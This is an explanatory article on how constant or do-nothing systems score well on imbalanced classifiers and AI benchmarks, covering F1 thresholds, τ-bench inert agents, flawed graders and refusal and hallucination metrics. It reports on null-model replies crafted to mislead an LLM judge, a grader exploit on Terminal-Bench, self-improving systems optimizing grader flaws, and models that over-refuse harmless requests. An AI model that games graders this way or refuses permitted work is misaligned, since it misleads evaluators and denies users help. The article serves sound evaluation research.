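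Macro-F1 also distorts the choice of which label to improve. Lipton and colleagues consider a system that has no information about two labels, one that applies to 50% of cases and one that applies to 10%. Always answering "yes" gives F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.18, for an average of 0.42. Perfecting the common label would raise the average to 0.59, while perfecting the rare one would raise it to 0.83. A developer with time to work on only one label therefore has much more to gain from the rare one, even though researchers usually describe macro-F1 as treating all labels equally.

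### Tuned F1 thresholds are unreliable

Developers rarely know the true probabilities, so they try many thresholds on a sample and keep the one with the highest F1. This exposes them to the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Lipton and colleagues compare this problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

They analyze a model whose scores are pure noise. The best threshold for it is one that flags everything, with an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). A developer might instead try a threshold that flags only the single highest-scoring case. With probability π, that case happens to be positive, and the F1 on a sample of *n* cases is then 2 / (1 + π*n*). The lucky flag beats always-yes whenever *n* is below 1/π², which is 10,000 cases at 1% prevalence and a million at 0.1%. (Lipton and colleagues use a slightly different denominator and get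 a limit of (1 − π) / π², or 9,900 cases at 1%.)

One such threshold would come out ahead only one time in a hundred at 1% prevalence, but a developer who tries them all is much more likely to find one that does so by luck. Lipton and colleagues simulated the search 10,000 times at each of several prevalences, with a million cases in every run. As the event became rarer, the chosen thresholds shifted from flagging nearly everything to flagging almost nothing. The same useless model can therefore end up answering yes almost every time or no almost every time, depending on the sample size. Accuracy is much safer in this respect, because the chance of choosing a wrong threshold for it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, whatever the prevalence.

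### Why training drifts toward the common class

Most classifiers are trained to minimize a smooth loss, usually log loss, rather than to maximize accuracy, which changes in jumps and so gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. Log loss is strictly proper, which means its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and those vary from case to case. Training can still produce a classifier that always answers no, for several reasons.

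The simplest reason a model always answers "no" is the default threshold. Software that turns probabilities into answers usually answers "yes" above 50%. If a model's calibrated probabilities range from 0.1% to 30%, it will never answer "yes", even though it can tell cases apart. Before concluding that a model has learned nothing, a developer should check its AUROC or lower the threshold.

Log loss also improves far more when a model learns the base rate than when it learns to detect the event. A model that starts out giving every case a probability of 50% has a log loss of 0.693. Learning to give every case the base rate of 1% lowers the loss to 0.056. The running detector, with calibrated probabilities, would get 0.033. More than 96% of the total improvement therefore comes from learning the base rate, which doesn't require using the input. A developer who stops training after the loss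 has fallen by nine tenths may have trained a constant system.

A neural network trained on several rare classes can also lose the ability to tell them apart, which Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. The last layer of a classifier holds a vector (a list of numbers) for each class, and the network picks the class whose vector best matches its internal description of the input. To simplify the mathematics, Fang and colleagues let those internal descriptions take any values within a fixed limit. They then gave some classes *R* times as many training examples as others. As *R* grew, the vectors of the rare classes moved closer together, and beyond a certain ratio they became identical, so the model gave all the rare classes equal probability whatever the input.

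The cause is again that the common classes account for nearly all of the loss, so training uses the limited budget to keep them apart. Fang and colleagues prove that the vectors merge as *R* tends to infinity. They find numerically that the vectors merge completely at a finite ratio, but leave the proof to others.

The prediction held up in real networks. The researchers trained two kinds of image classifier on two standard sets of ten classes each, one of clothing and one of animals and vehicles, and made three, five or seven of the classes common. In both kinds of network, the vectors of the rare classes merged once *R* was large enough. In another experiment, they gave each rare class only five or six images and varied the number of images in the common classes. When the common classes had 1,000 times as many images, the networks mistook many rare images for common classes. Accuracy on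 the rare classes was therefore worse than with equal numbers, and sometimes below 10%, even though those classes had lost no data.

Minority collapse needs at least two rare classes, so it does not explain why a yes/no detector would always answer "no". In one network, the vectors of the three rare classes fully merged only at extreme ratios, 3,000 on one dataset and 5,000 on the other. Minority collapse matters most for systems that must tell several rare faults or diseases apart, where a network may learn to detect that something unusual is present but not to identify it.

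Reinforcement learning, which reinforces the answers that earn a model a high reward, can lead more directly to a constant answer. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes training language models to predict what share of people would choose each of two options. The researchers used GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The models ended up writing the same reasoning and predicting 50% for each option in every problem. The researchers think this may be partly because 50% was the most common value in the data.

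The method divided each answer's advantage over the group by the spread of the group's rewards, which can magnify tiny differences. Removing this step worked, while several other changes did not help. The labels stayed the same, so their distribution cannot have been the whole cause.

A model that has drifted to a constant answer also tends to keep giving it, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts at the same case. If a model answers "no" 99% of the time, eight attempts at a positive case will all be "no" about 92% of the time. All eight then get the same low reward, so the model learns nothing from that case.

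In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a small language model to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient will need readmission. They use a version of GRPO that balances the skewed classes in each training batch and leaves out uninformative cases, where every sampled answer earns the same reward.

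### Reweighting, resampling and choosing a threshold afterward

Developers have three common remedies. They can count each positive more heavily in the loss (reweighting), change the mix of training cases by repeating positives or dropping negatives (resampling), or train on the unaltered data with a proper loss and choose the threshold afterward.

Weighting positives by *w*, repeating each positive *w* times and keeping only one in *w* negatives all multiply the model's learned odds by *w*. With *w* = 99, the model gives a case whose true probability is 1% a probability of 50%. Answering "yes" above 50% after such training is the same as answering "yes" above 1 / (1 + *w*) after ordinary training. A developer who balances the classes at 1% prevalence has therefore chosen the threshold for balanced accuracy, perhaps without meaning to. For the graded detector above, that choice produces 710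 false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms should use a weight of 19, whatever the prevalence.

Reweighting and resampling distort a model's predicted probabilities. If the developer of the running example's detector trains it on balanced classes, it will learn to predict a probability of 94.7% for flagged cases, of which only 15.4% are positive, and 9.5% for unflagged cases, of which 0.1% are positive. AUROC measures only ranking, so it stays at 0.925 despite these errors. The Brier skill score drops from 0.13 to −4.4, far worse than predicting the base rate for every case. A patient who is told the risk is 95% when it is really 15% may agree to an operation that nobody would otherwise suggest.

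Dividing the stated odds by *w* reverses this damage, turning 18 to 1 back into 18 to 99. This works only if the developer knows *w* and the model learned the balanced probabilities accurately. Balancing the sample makes accurate learning harder because it discards data. With 100 positives and 9,900 negatives, dropping negatives until the classes match removes 9,800 of them, and the remaining 100 provide little information about how often the detector will raise a false alarm.

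In principle, then, ordinary training followed by a chosen threshold does everything the other two remedies do without distorting the predicted probabilities. The evidence that the other remedies sometimes do better comes from models that cannot represent the true probabilities or have too little data to learn them. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues show that choosing a threshold on unweighted scores can fall short of the best F1, because weighting also changes which patterns a limited model learns. They recommend training several classifiers with different weights and keeping the one with the best F1.

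Fang and colleagues found that repeating the rare images helped their networks. With five common and five rare classes of clothing, one network's accuracy on the rare classes rose from 20% to 57%. With seven common classes, the other network's accuracy rose only from 5.5% to 8.1%. They repeated each rare image up to 1,000 times, enough to fully balance the classes, but 1,000 repetitions never gave the best test accuracy.

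Older studies of simpler models also had mixed results. A research announcement in KDnuggets (2001), a data-mining newsletter, reported that roughly equal classes generally gave the highest AUROC, but only when the total number of training cases was fixed. Its writer still thought it best in theory to use all the available data and change the criterion that the algorithm optimizes. Drummond and Holte, in *C4.5, Class Imbalance, and Cost Sensitivity*, compared the two kinds of resampling on C4.5, a program that learns decision trees. Dropping negatives worked reasonably well, but repeating positives often made little difference to the trees. Drummond and Holte also advise including the constant system with the lower misclassification cost in every comparison, since it can beat a tree trained on resampled data even when the costs of the two errors are only modestly unequal.

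It makes sense to start with ordinary training and a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does, and to try weighting only if the model ranks cases poorly. Either way, the developer should set the threshold on data outside the test set, so that a lucky choice does not inflate the final score.

### When the constant answer is the right one

Someone could object that nothing has gone wrong in any of this. The developer asked for the highest accuracy, and the optimizer achieved it, without exploiting a loophole, by producing a system that always answers no.

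If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, a person who hears the running detector's alarm should do nothing, because the alarm is false 85% of the time. Always answering no is then the best policy available. If whoever chose accuracy as the goal cared more about misses, the mistake was in that choice. Even when the two errors are equally bad for one user, the developer should keep the detector's scores, because another user who weighs the two errors differently could act on them.

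Drummond and Holte (2005) argue in *Severe Class Imbalance* that when one class is very rare, even the best possible classifier often barely does better than always giving the same answer, so better algorithms cannot solve the problem. They judge a classifier by the share of the constant system's errors that it removes. Cutting an error rate from 1% to 0.4% removes 60% of the errors, which they consider as respectable as cutting it from 50% to 20% on balanced classes.

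In their main example, scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. For each of the three levels of difficulty they chose, the table gives the share of errors that the best possible classifier removes, calculated from the same assumptions.

| Error rate when classes are equal | Equal classes | 10 negatives per positive | 99 negatives per positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | almost none | almost none |
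| 25% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

A classifier with a 10% error rate on balanced data looks strong. When only 1% of cases are events, the most accurate way to use its scores catches 30 of every 100 events and raises 10 false alarms. This gives an error rate of 0.8%, compared with 1% for a system that always predicts no event.

The reason is again the strength of the evidence. Drummond and Holte describe a clue with three possible values. The value that most strongly favors "yes" appears in 120 of 200 positives and 20 of 200 negatives, a ratio of 6 to 1. Once negatives outnumber positives by more than 6 to 1, even cases with that value are more likely to be negative, so no algorithm that uses only this clue can be more accurate than always answering "no".

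Practical algorithms fall short of the best possible classifier. On the easiest problem tested, one that copies the label of the most similar training case made 80% fewer errors than always-no when the classes were balanced, but only 10% fewer at 50 to 1, and it did worse than always-no beyond 100 to 1. The limit does not apply where some evidence is close to conclusive. In an informal check of ten datasets, C4.5 divided nearly all the cases in one set of chess positions into groups containing a single class, and its error rate stayed very low however rare one class became.

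In *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte complain that the measures researchers have adopted in place of accuracy tend to hide this problem. They have a point, since AUROC can be 0.925 whether 5% or 85% of the alarms are false. But their own method, which considers how serious errors are as well as how often they occur, also shows how always answering "no" stops scoring best. The result depends on the number of negatives per positive divided by the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. If a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, 99 to 1 becomes about 5 to 1, and an alarm that favors "yes" by 18 to 1 is worth acting on. Per 10,000 cases, always answering "no" then does as much harm as 1,900 false alarms, while the detector in the running example does as much harm as 685, a reduction of 64%.

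Drummond and Holte accept this but warn that the costs must be about as lopsided as the classes. They think that may be true of train wheel failures, which can cause major accidents. They also exclude tasks where finding a few positives is enough, as in some searches, and tasks where a small improvement is very valuable.

Their claim that better algorithms are not the answer holds for a fixed set of inputs. "Best possible" means the best anyone could do with those measurements, and new measurements can raise that limit. For example, the AI agents that validated their own findings in a production codebase had evidence that a single function does not contain.

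Drummond and Holte advise changing the question before changing the algorithm. A railway, for example, could predict which axle, car or train will have a failure instead of which wheel will fail. If each wheel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing and failures were independent, a train with 400 wheels would have about a 4% chance of at least one failure. The positive class becomes nearly 400 times as common, although inspectors must then check the whole train after each alarm. Researchers studying telephone fraud had done something similar by classifying whole days of phone use instead of single calls, mainly to reduce noise. This also made the fraud less rare.

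## Tests of AI assistants and agents that an inert system can pass

A constant system can also do well on a test that doesn't involve a classifier, as long as the test counts one fixed behavior as correct often enough. For example, a language model might refuse every request or answer "I don't know" to every question. An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, might do nothing.

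### The airline agent that does nothing

τ-bench, released in 2024, tests agents on customer service. A second language model plays a customer who wants, say, to change a flight. The agent has a written policy to follow, and tools that look things up in the company's database or change it. The original release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, a wiki page. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the database with the state that a correct solution would have left. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, call this final-state evaluation and point out that it accepts any route to the right state. Some tasks also require certain text in the agent's messages.

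In τ-bench's airline tasks, some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and explains that it can't be refunded, leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returns immediately without reading the request also leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues ran such an agent in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), and it passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%). An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, passed 35%.

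An agent's overall score, like accuracy, is a weighted average. Here the tasks that need no change have a weight of 0.38, and those that need a change have a weight of 0.62. Very different agents can therefore get the same score. The two working agents below are invented.

| Agent | No change needed | Change needed | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Often gives in to forbidden requests | 0% | 56% | 35% |
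| Middling at both | 50% | 26% | 35% |

Averaging the two success rates, as balanced accuracy does, would not help much, because the inert agent would get 0.5 and the middling one 0.38. An agent that has to make one particular change to a database can easily score below 0.5 by failing at both kinds of task, whereas a system that scores below 0.5 on a yes/no test is doing worse than guessing. Multiplying the two rates, as researchers do for monitors of a model's reasoning, is better because it gives the inert agent 0 and the middling one 0.13, but reporting both rates is better still.

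τ-bench's measure of reliability makes the comparison worse. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in every one of *k* independent attempts at a task. A working agent's pass^k can only fall or stay level as *k* rises. The inert agent does the same thing every time, so it gets 38% for any *k*.

Real agents also lose points by making wrong changes to the database. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues studied failed runs on τ-bench in *SABER* (2025) and separated actions that change the database from those that only read it. For three models, each additional deviation from the correct number of changes cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. An inert agent makes no wrong changes, which probably helps explain how it outscored an agent that attempted the tasks.

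The inert agent of Zhu and colleagues passed only 6.0% of the retail tasks. The grader works the same way there, but far fewer retail customers ask for something impossible. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) fed an empty run to the official scoring function. It passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, because those five require neither a change to the database nor any particular text. The two results differ by about two tasks, and neither study explains why.

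### What the corrections to τ-bench changed

The benchmark has had many repairs since. Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some answer keys were wrong or required cancellations that the policy forbids, and some tasks involved dates that had already passed. The leaderboard's cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26 tasks. In March 2026 Sierra Research, which maintains the benchmark, released a version called τ³-bench. Sierra Research's *τ-Bench* page lists more than 75 task fixes based on the *SABER* analysis, such as removing incorrect expected actions, clarifying instructions and correcting impossible constraints.

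These repairs make the answer keys more accurate, but don't necessarily make them harder for an inert agent to satisfy. On the 26-task version, the inert agent could score anywhere from 0 to 73%, depending on how many of its 19 passes remained after the cleaning.

The best evidence on the current airline tasks comes from *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), which checked the graders of several agent benchmarks by running attempts known to be right or wrong. Its audit of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench, covered 146 airline and banking tasks. In 24 of the airline tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database. In 23 of those, the grader also requires no text, so an inert agent gets full marks on those 23. If the airline set still has 50 tasks, an inert agent passes at least 46% of it, a larger share than in the original τ-bench.

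The audit appears to have used the corrected tasks, since the banking tasks arrived with the March 2026 release. Correcting the tasks may have raised the inert agent's score. If an answer key wrongly expects a cancellation, deleting that action corrects the key but can leave a task in which nothing should change, so an agent that does nothing passes.

On 33 other tasks in the audit, the grader rejected an empty run but accepted at least one attempt that missed a step or got one value slightly wrong. It caught an average of 53% of such attempts on those tasks.

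A benchmark could stop an inert agent from passing in at least two ways. It could require the agent to explain to the customer why the request is impossible. Or it could pair each forbidden request with a nearly identical one that the policy allows, such as a refund on a refundable ticket, and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. As with PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, an agent that always does nothing would get no pairs right, and neither would one that grants every refund.

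Other benchmarks avoid the problem because every task requires the agent to produce something. Zhang, Bai and colleagues also tried an empty run on 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, and a related set of scientific tasks, and it failed all of them.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found the airline problem while drawing up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a set of questions for people who build or use tests of agents. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Two of its three parts cover conditions that a sound test must meet. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. An airline task that an inert agent can pass lacks task validity,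 because passing it requires no knowledge of ticketing rules.

Several items on the checklist apply directly to constant systems. The correct final state should be complex enough that trivial changes can't produce it. An agent should not be able to pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. (Another trivial agent, which replied with the entire database, scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail ones.) Developers should also investigate odd results in trial runs, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks.

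The third part of the checklist covers the reporting of confidence intervals, the scores of non-AI baselines such as human experts, and the scores of trivial agents, "e.g., one that does nothing". Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found that nine did not report a trivial agent. The exception was GAIA, a test for general assistants, whose developers had included a search engine as one. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, an agent that did nothing could pass 4.4% of tasks because the right answer to some questions is "N/A" and the grader accepted an empty reply to them.

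The numbers in the checklist study date from 2025, and current agents score well above the inert one. Keren and colleagues report scores of 0.82 to 0.94 for Gemini-3-Flash on τ²-bench, but the same model scored between 0.28 and 0.61 on a harder set of tasks they built. If an inert agent would get 0 on those tasks, a score of 0.28 means the model solved more than a quarter of them, but if it would get 0.38, as on the original airline tasks, the model scored lower than an agent that does nothing.

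### When the grader is at fault

An inert system can also succeed because the grader gives credit for an answer that is plainly wrong. Its score then doesn't depend on how often that answer is right.

In the best-known case, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which returned the same text whatever the instruction. One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, gave a chatbot 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 model judged whether each reply was better than one from a reference model. A text designed to mislead the judge won 86.5% of comparisons after the benchmark's correction for length, while the best verified model at the time had won 57.5%. The same approach scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best verified scores were 82.6 and 8.96 respectively.

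Zheng and colleagues also tried fixed replies that merely praised themselves or asked for a high mark, and these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. The benchmark's mix of items was sound, because no single reply is a good answer to many of its 805 instructions. A judge that could not be misled would have given every null model a score close to zero.

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of agent benchmarks. They found that an empty reply passed every task in FieldWorkArena, a test of work at sites such as factories and warehouses. An empty reply cannot be the right answer to every such task, so this grader was flawed too.

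Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found a milder version in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. The original grader checked the form of the submission and the agent's account of its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. An empty file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as correct ones.

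ComtradeBench had a second fault that an empty submission would not have revealed. The software around the model handled retries, duplicates and the final submission, which left the model with almost nothing to decide. A simple script with no language model scored 96.8 out of 100, and two leading models scored 97.5 each. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then let the models make those decisions and graded the records by F1 against the true set. Scores for eight models then ranged from 0 to 0.974. Both changes were needed, because even a good grader gives the same score to models that all submit the same file.

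τ-bench lies between the two kinds of fault. Its grader reads the database correctly, but it ignores whether the customer got an answer, and the mix of tasks determines how much that omission matters. It was worth 38 points on the airline tasks and about 5 on the retail tasks.

Comparing an inert agent's score with the share of items whose answer key matches its behavior shows whether the fault lies in the grader or in the mix of tasks. On the original airline tasks, the key matches on 19 of 50 items, and the agent scores 38%, so the mix of tasks explains the whole score. If an inert agent scores well above the matching share, the grader is accepting wrong answers. A faulty grader needs repair, while a lopsided mix needs new tasks or separate scores for each kind of task.

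### Graders that always give the same verdict

A grader is a detector that answers "pass" or "fail", so one that always gives the same answer can also score well on a test of graders. Zhang, Bai and colleagues mainly wanted AI agents to write graders for tasks that lack one, and they had to check that the graders worked. One of their rules is that each set of trial attempts must include some that should pass and some that should fail, so that a constant grader would be caught.

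In their Terminal-Bench data, 67 of 189 trial attempts deserved to pass and 122 deserved to fail. Accuracy would not have been enough, because a grader that always answered "fail" would be right 65% of the time. They used Cohen's kappa, which gives any constant grader a score of 0. Graders written with their own method scored 0.465, and the best of seven other methods scored 0.387.

One method produced graders that rejected an empty attempt on 97% of the tasks but accepted the reference solution on only 45%. They would have scored 97% on a test made only of empty attempts. The official graders of established benchmarks mostly made the opposite error, accepting work that was wrong.

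Flaws in a grader matter more when its verdicts are used to train a system. Zhang, Bai and colleagues warn that a self-improving system will optimize for any flaw in its grader instead of for the task, another example of Goodhart's law. An agent trained on the original airline tasks could collect 38% of the available reward before learning to use any tools.

### Refusing every request

Developers test whether a chatbot will help with dangerous requests by sending it a list of them and counting refusals. If every request on the list is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. So does a broken model that returns blank replies, if the grader only checks replies for harmful content. Such a test includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the model would refuse those too. Public inquiries held after disasters have a similar gap, because they only examine cases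 in which someone who always predicts disaster would have been right.

The obvious remedy is to add requests that deserve an answer. XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024), has 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous on the surface, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a computer program. It contrasts them with 200 prompts that a model should refuse. A constant policy does well on only one of the two lists:

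| Policy | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Right on all 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| Answer everything | 0% | 100% | 56% |

If refusing counts as the "yes" answer, the first column is recall and the second is specificity. The last column is the least useful of the three because it depends on how many prompts of each kind the test happens to include.

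*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea on a larger scale. It has 80,000 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse, including about 1,000 especially difficult ones. It also has 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. Some apparent gains in safety may therefore come from refusing more readily, much as lowering a detector's threshold raises its recall.

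Developers have started reporting both rates. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), which describes the models' safety tests, reports one evaluation for requests that violate the company's policies and another for benign requests. The two rates need to come from the same model version with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could report refusals from a cautious setup and helpfulness from a permissive one.

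A low rate of wrongful refusal can still affect many people, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it refuses 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of its refusals are wrongful. Refusal rates from XSTest or OR-Bench should not be used in this calculation, because their harmless prompts are much harder to tell from harmful ones than ordinary harmless requests are.

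The score also depends on how the grader defines a refusal. If it searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", a blank reply to a harmless prompt does not count as a refusal, so a model that returns only blanks would get a perfect score on both lists. A test can prevent this by also checking that replies to harmless prompts are useful.

### Never answering a question

On a test of factual knowledge, a model can decline every question or answer every question however little it knows. The scoring method determines which of these constant policies looks good.

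Plain accuracy gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They compare models tuned to such tests to students who never leave an exam question blank.

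A score that counts only false statements has the opposite fault. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, sorts replies into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. Its hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The denominator contains every question the model did not get right, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The rate is 0% for a model that never answers, and 100% for a model that always answers, is never partly correct, and gets at least one question wrong.

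The hallucination rate is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are false. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%. The share of all questions that a model answers incorrectly is the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy).

Leading models differ widely on this measure. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A rate of 4% is useful because it means that a model answers at most 4% of all questions incorrectly. But without the model's accuracy, a reader cannot tell whether it is knowledgeable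 and recognizes its limits or hardly ever answers.

### Scores that discourage both guessing and silence

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. The test sets a confidence level *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

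p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*, so the best policy is to answer when confidence is above the stated level and otherwise decline. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. Net benefit applies the same penalty to a false alarm, for the same reason.

AA-Omniscience's main score, the Omniscience Index, sets *t* at 50%. It is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0.

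When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Whether this is a flaw in the benchmark depends on how the model will be used. If a false answer does as much harm as a true one does good, a model that is wrong more often than right is worse than no model. But for someone who can easily check answers, the penalty for wrong ones is too harsh.

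Another option is the harmonic mean that Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) used for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that never answers gets 0, because it has no correct answers. In terms of counts, the score is

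2 × correct / (questions + attempts)

This score has the same form as F1, so another answer raises it when the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Weaker models therefore have more reason to guess. A model that scores 0.2 gains by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 10%, while one that scores 0.8 gains only above 40%.

OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, also from 2025, gives results on SimpleQA for two of its models. The last four rows of this table follow from the first three.

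| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% | 0% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% | 0% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% | 100% |
| Hallucination rate | 33% | 99% | 0% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |

On accuracy, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The silent model ranks first on the hallucination rate and under both penalties. Only the harmonic mean ranks gpt-5-thinking-mini first and the silent model last. It does so because it is lenient about wrong answers, so a model with a score of 0.30 should answer whenever it is more than 15% sure. If an evaluator reports the first three rows, readers can apply whatever penalty they choose.

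Adding unanswerable questions is another way to reward restraint, but it has the same problem as the airline tasks. If 38% of the questions are unanswerable and declining them counts as correct, a model that declines every question scores 38%.

On a multiple-choice test with *k* options per question, a random guess is right with probability 1/k. If a right answer earns one point, deducting 1/(k − 1) points for each wrong answer makes the expected score of a random guess zero. With four options, the deduction is a third of a point. Anyone who can rule out one option still gains on average by guessing among the rest.

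### Running trivial agents before real ones

All of these faults would have been easier to notice if the benchmark's developers had published scores for a few systems with no ability. The highest-scoring one varies from test to test, as the Dutch Draw shows for yes/no questions, so it makes sense to try several.

| System | What it does | What a high score may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Returns at once with no output | Many tasks need no change, or the grader accepts blanks |
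| Constant | Gives one ordinary reply, such as a refusal or "I don't know" | One answer is right too often, or the test covers only one kind of item |
| Random | Picks among the allowed answers or actions | There are few options, or the grader rewards lucky hits |
| Simple script | Follows fixed steps without a model | The surrounding software does the work |

The random system needs many runs, and the developer should publish the average and the spread. The other inert systems need only one run each if the grader is consistent. A constant reply should be one that a real system might give. On a multiple-choice test, the developer should try each option as the constant reply, because the option that is most often correct sets the baseline score.

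An empty agent is cheap to run because it makes no calls to a language model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested the graders of three benchmarks with prepared submissions, including empty ones, and their audit ran in seconds without any model calls. A developer can therefore repeat the check after every change to the tasks. This matters because correcting an answer key can raise the empty agent's score.

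The highest trivial score belongs in the same table as the results for real agents, so that readers can calculate skill scores. On the airline tasks, where the trivial score is 38%, the GPT-4o agent's 35% becomes (0.35 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or −0.05. An agent with 80% would get 0.68. Readers would learn more from separate results for tasks that need action and tasks that need restraint than from either the raw score or the skill score.

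A benchmark can be insecure even if all four systems score low on it. An empty run failed every Terminal-Bench task that Zhang, Bai and colleagues tried, yet they cite an exploit that scored 100% on that benchmark without solving any task. Running trivial agents shows which points can be scored by accident, but finding deliberate exploits requires people to try to break the grader.
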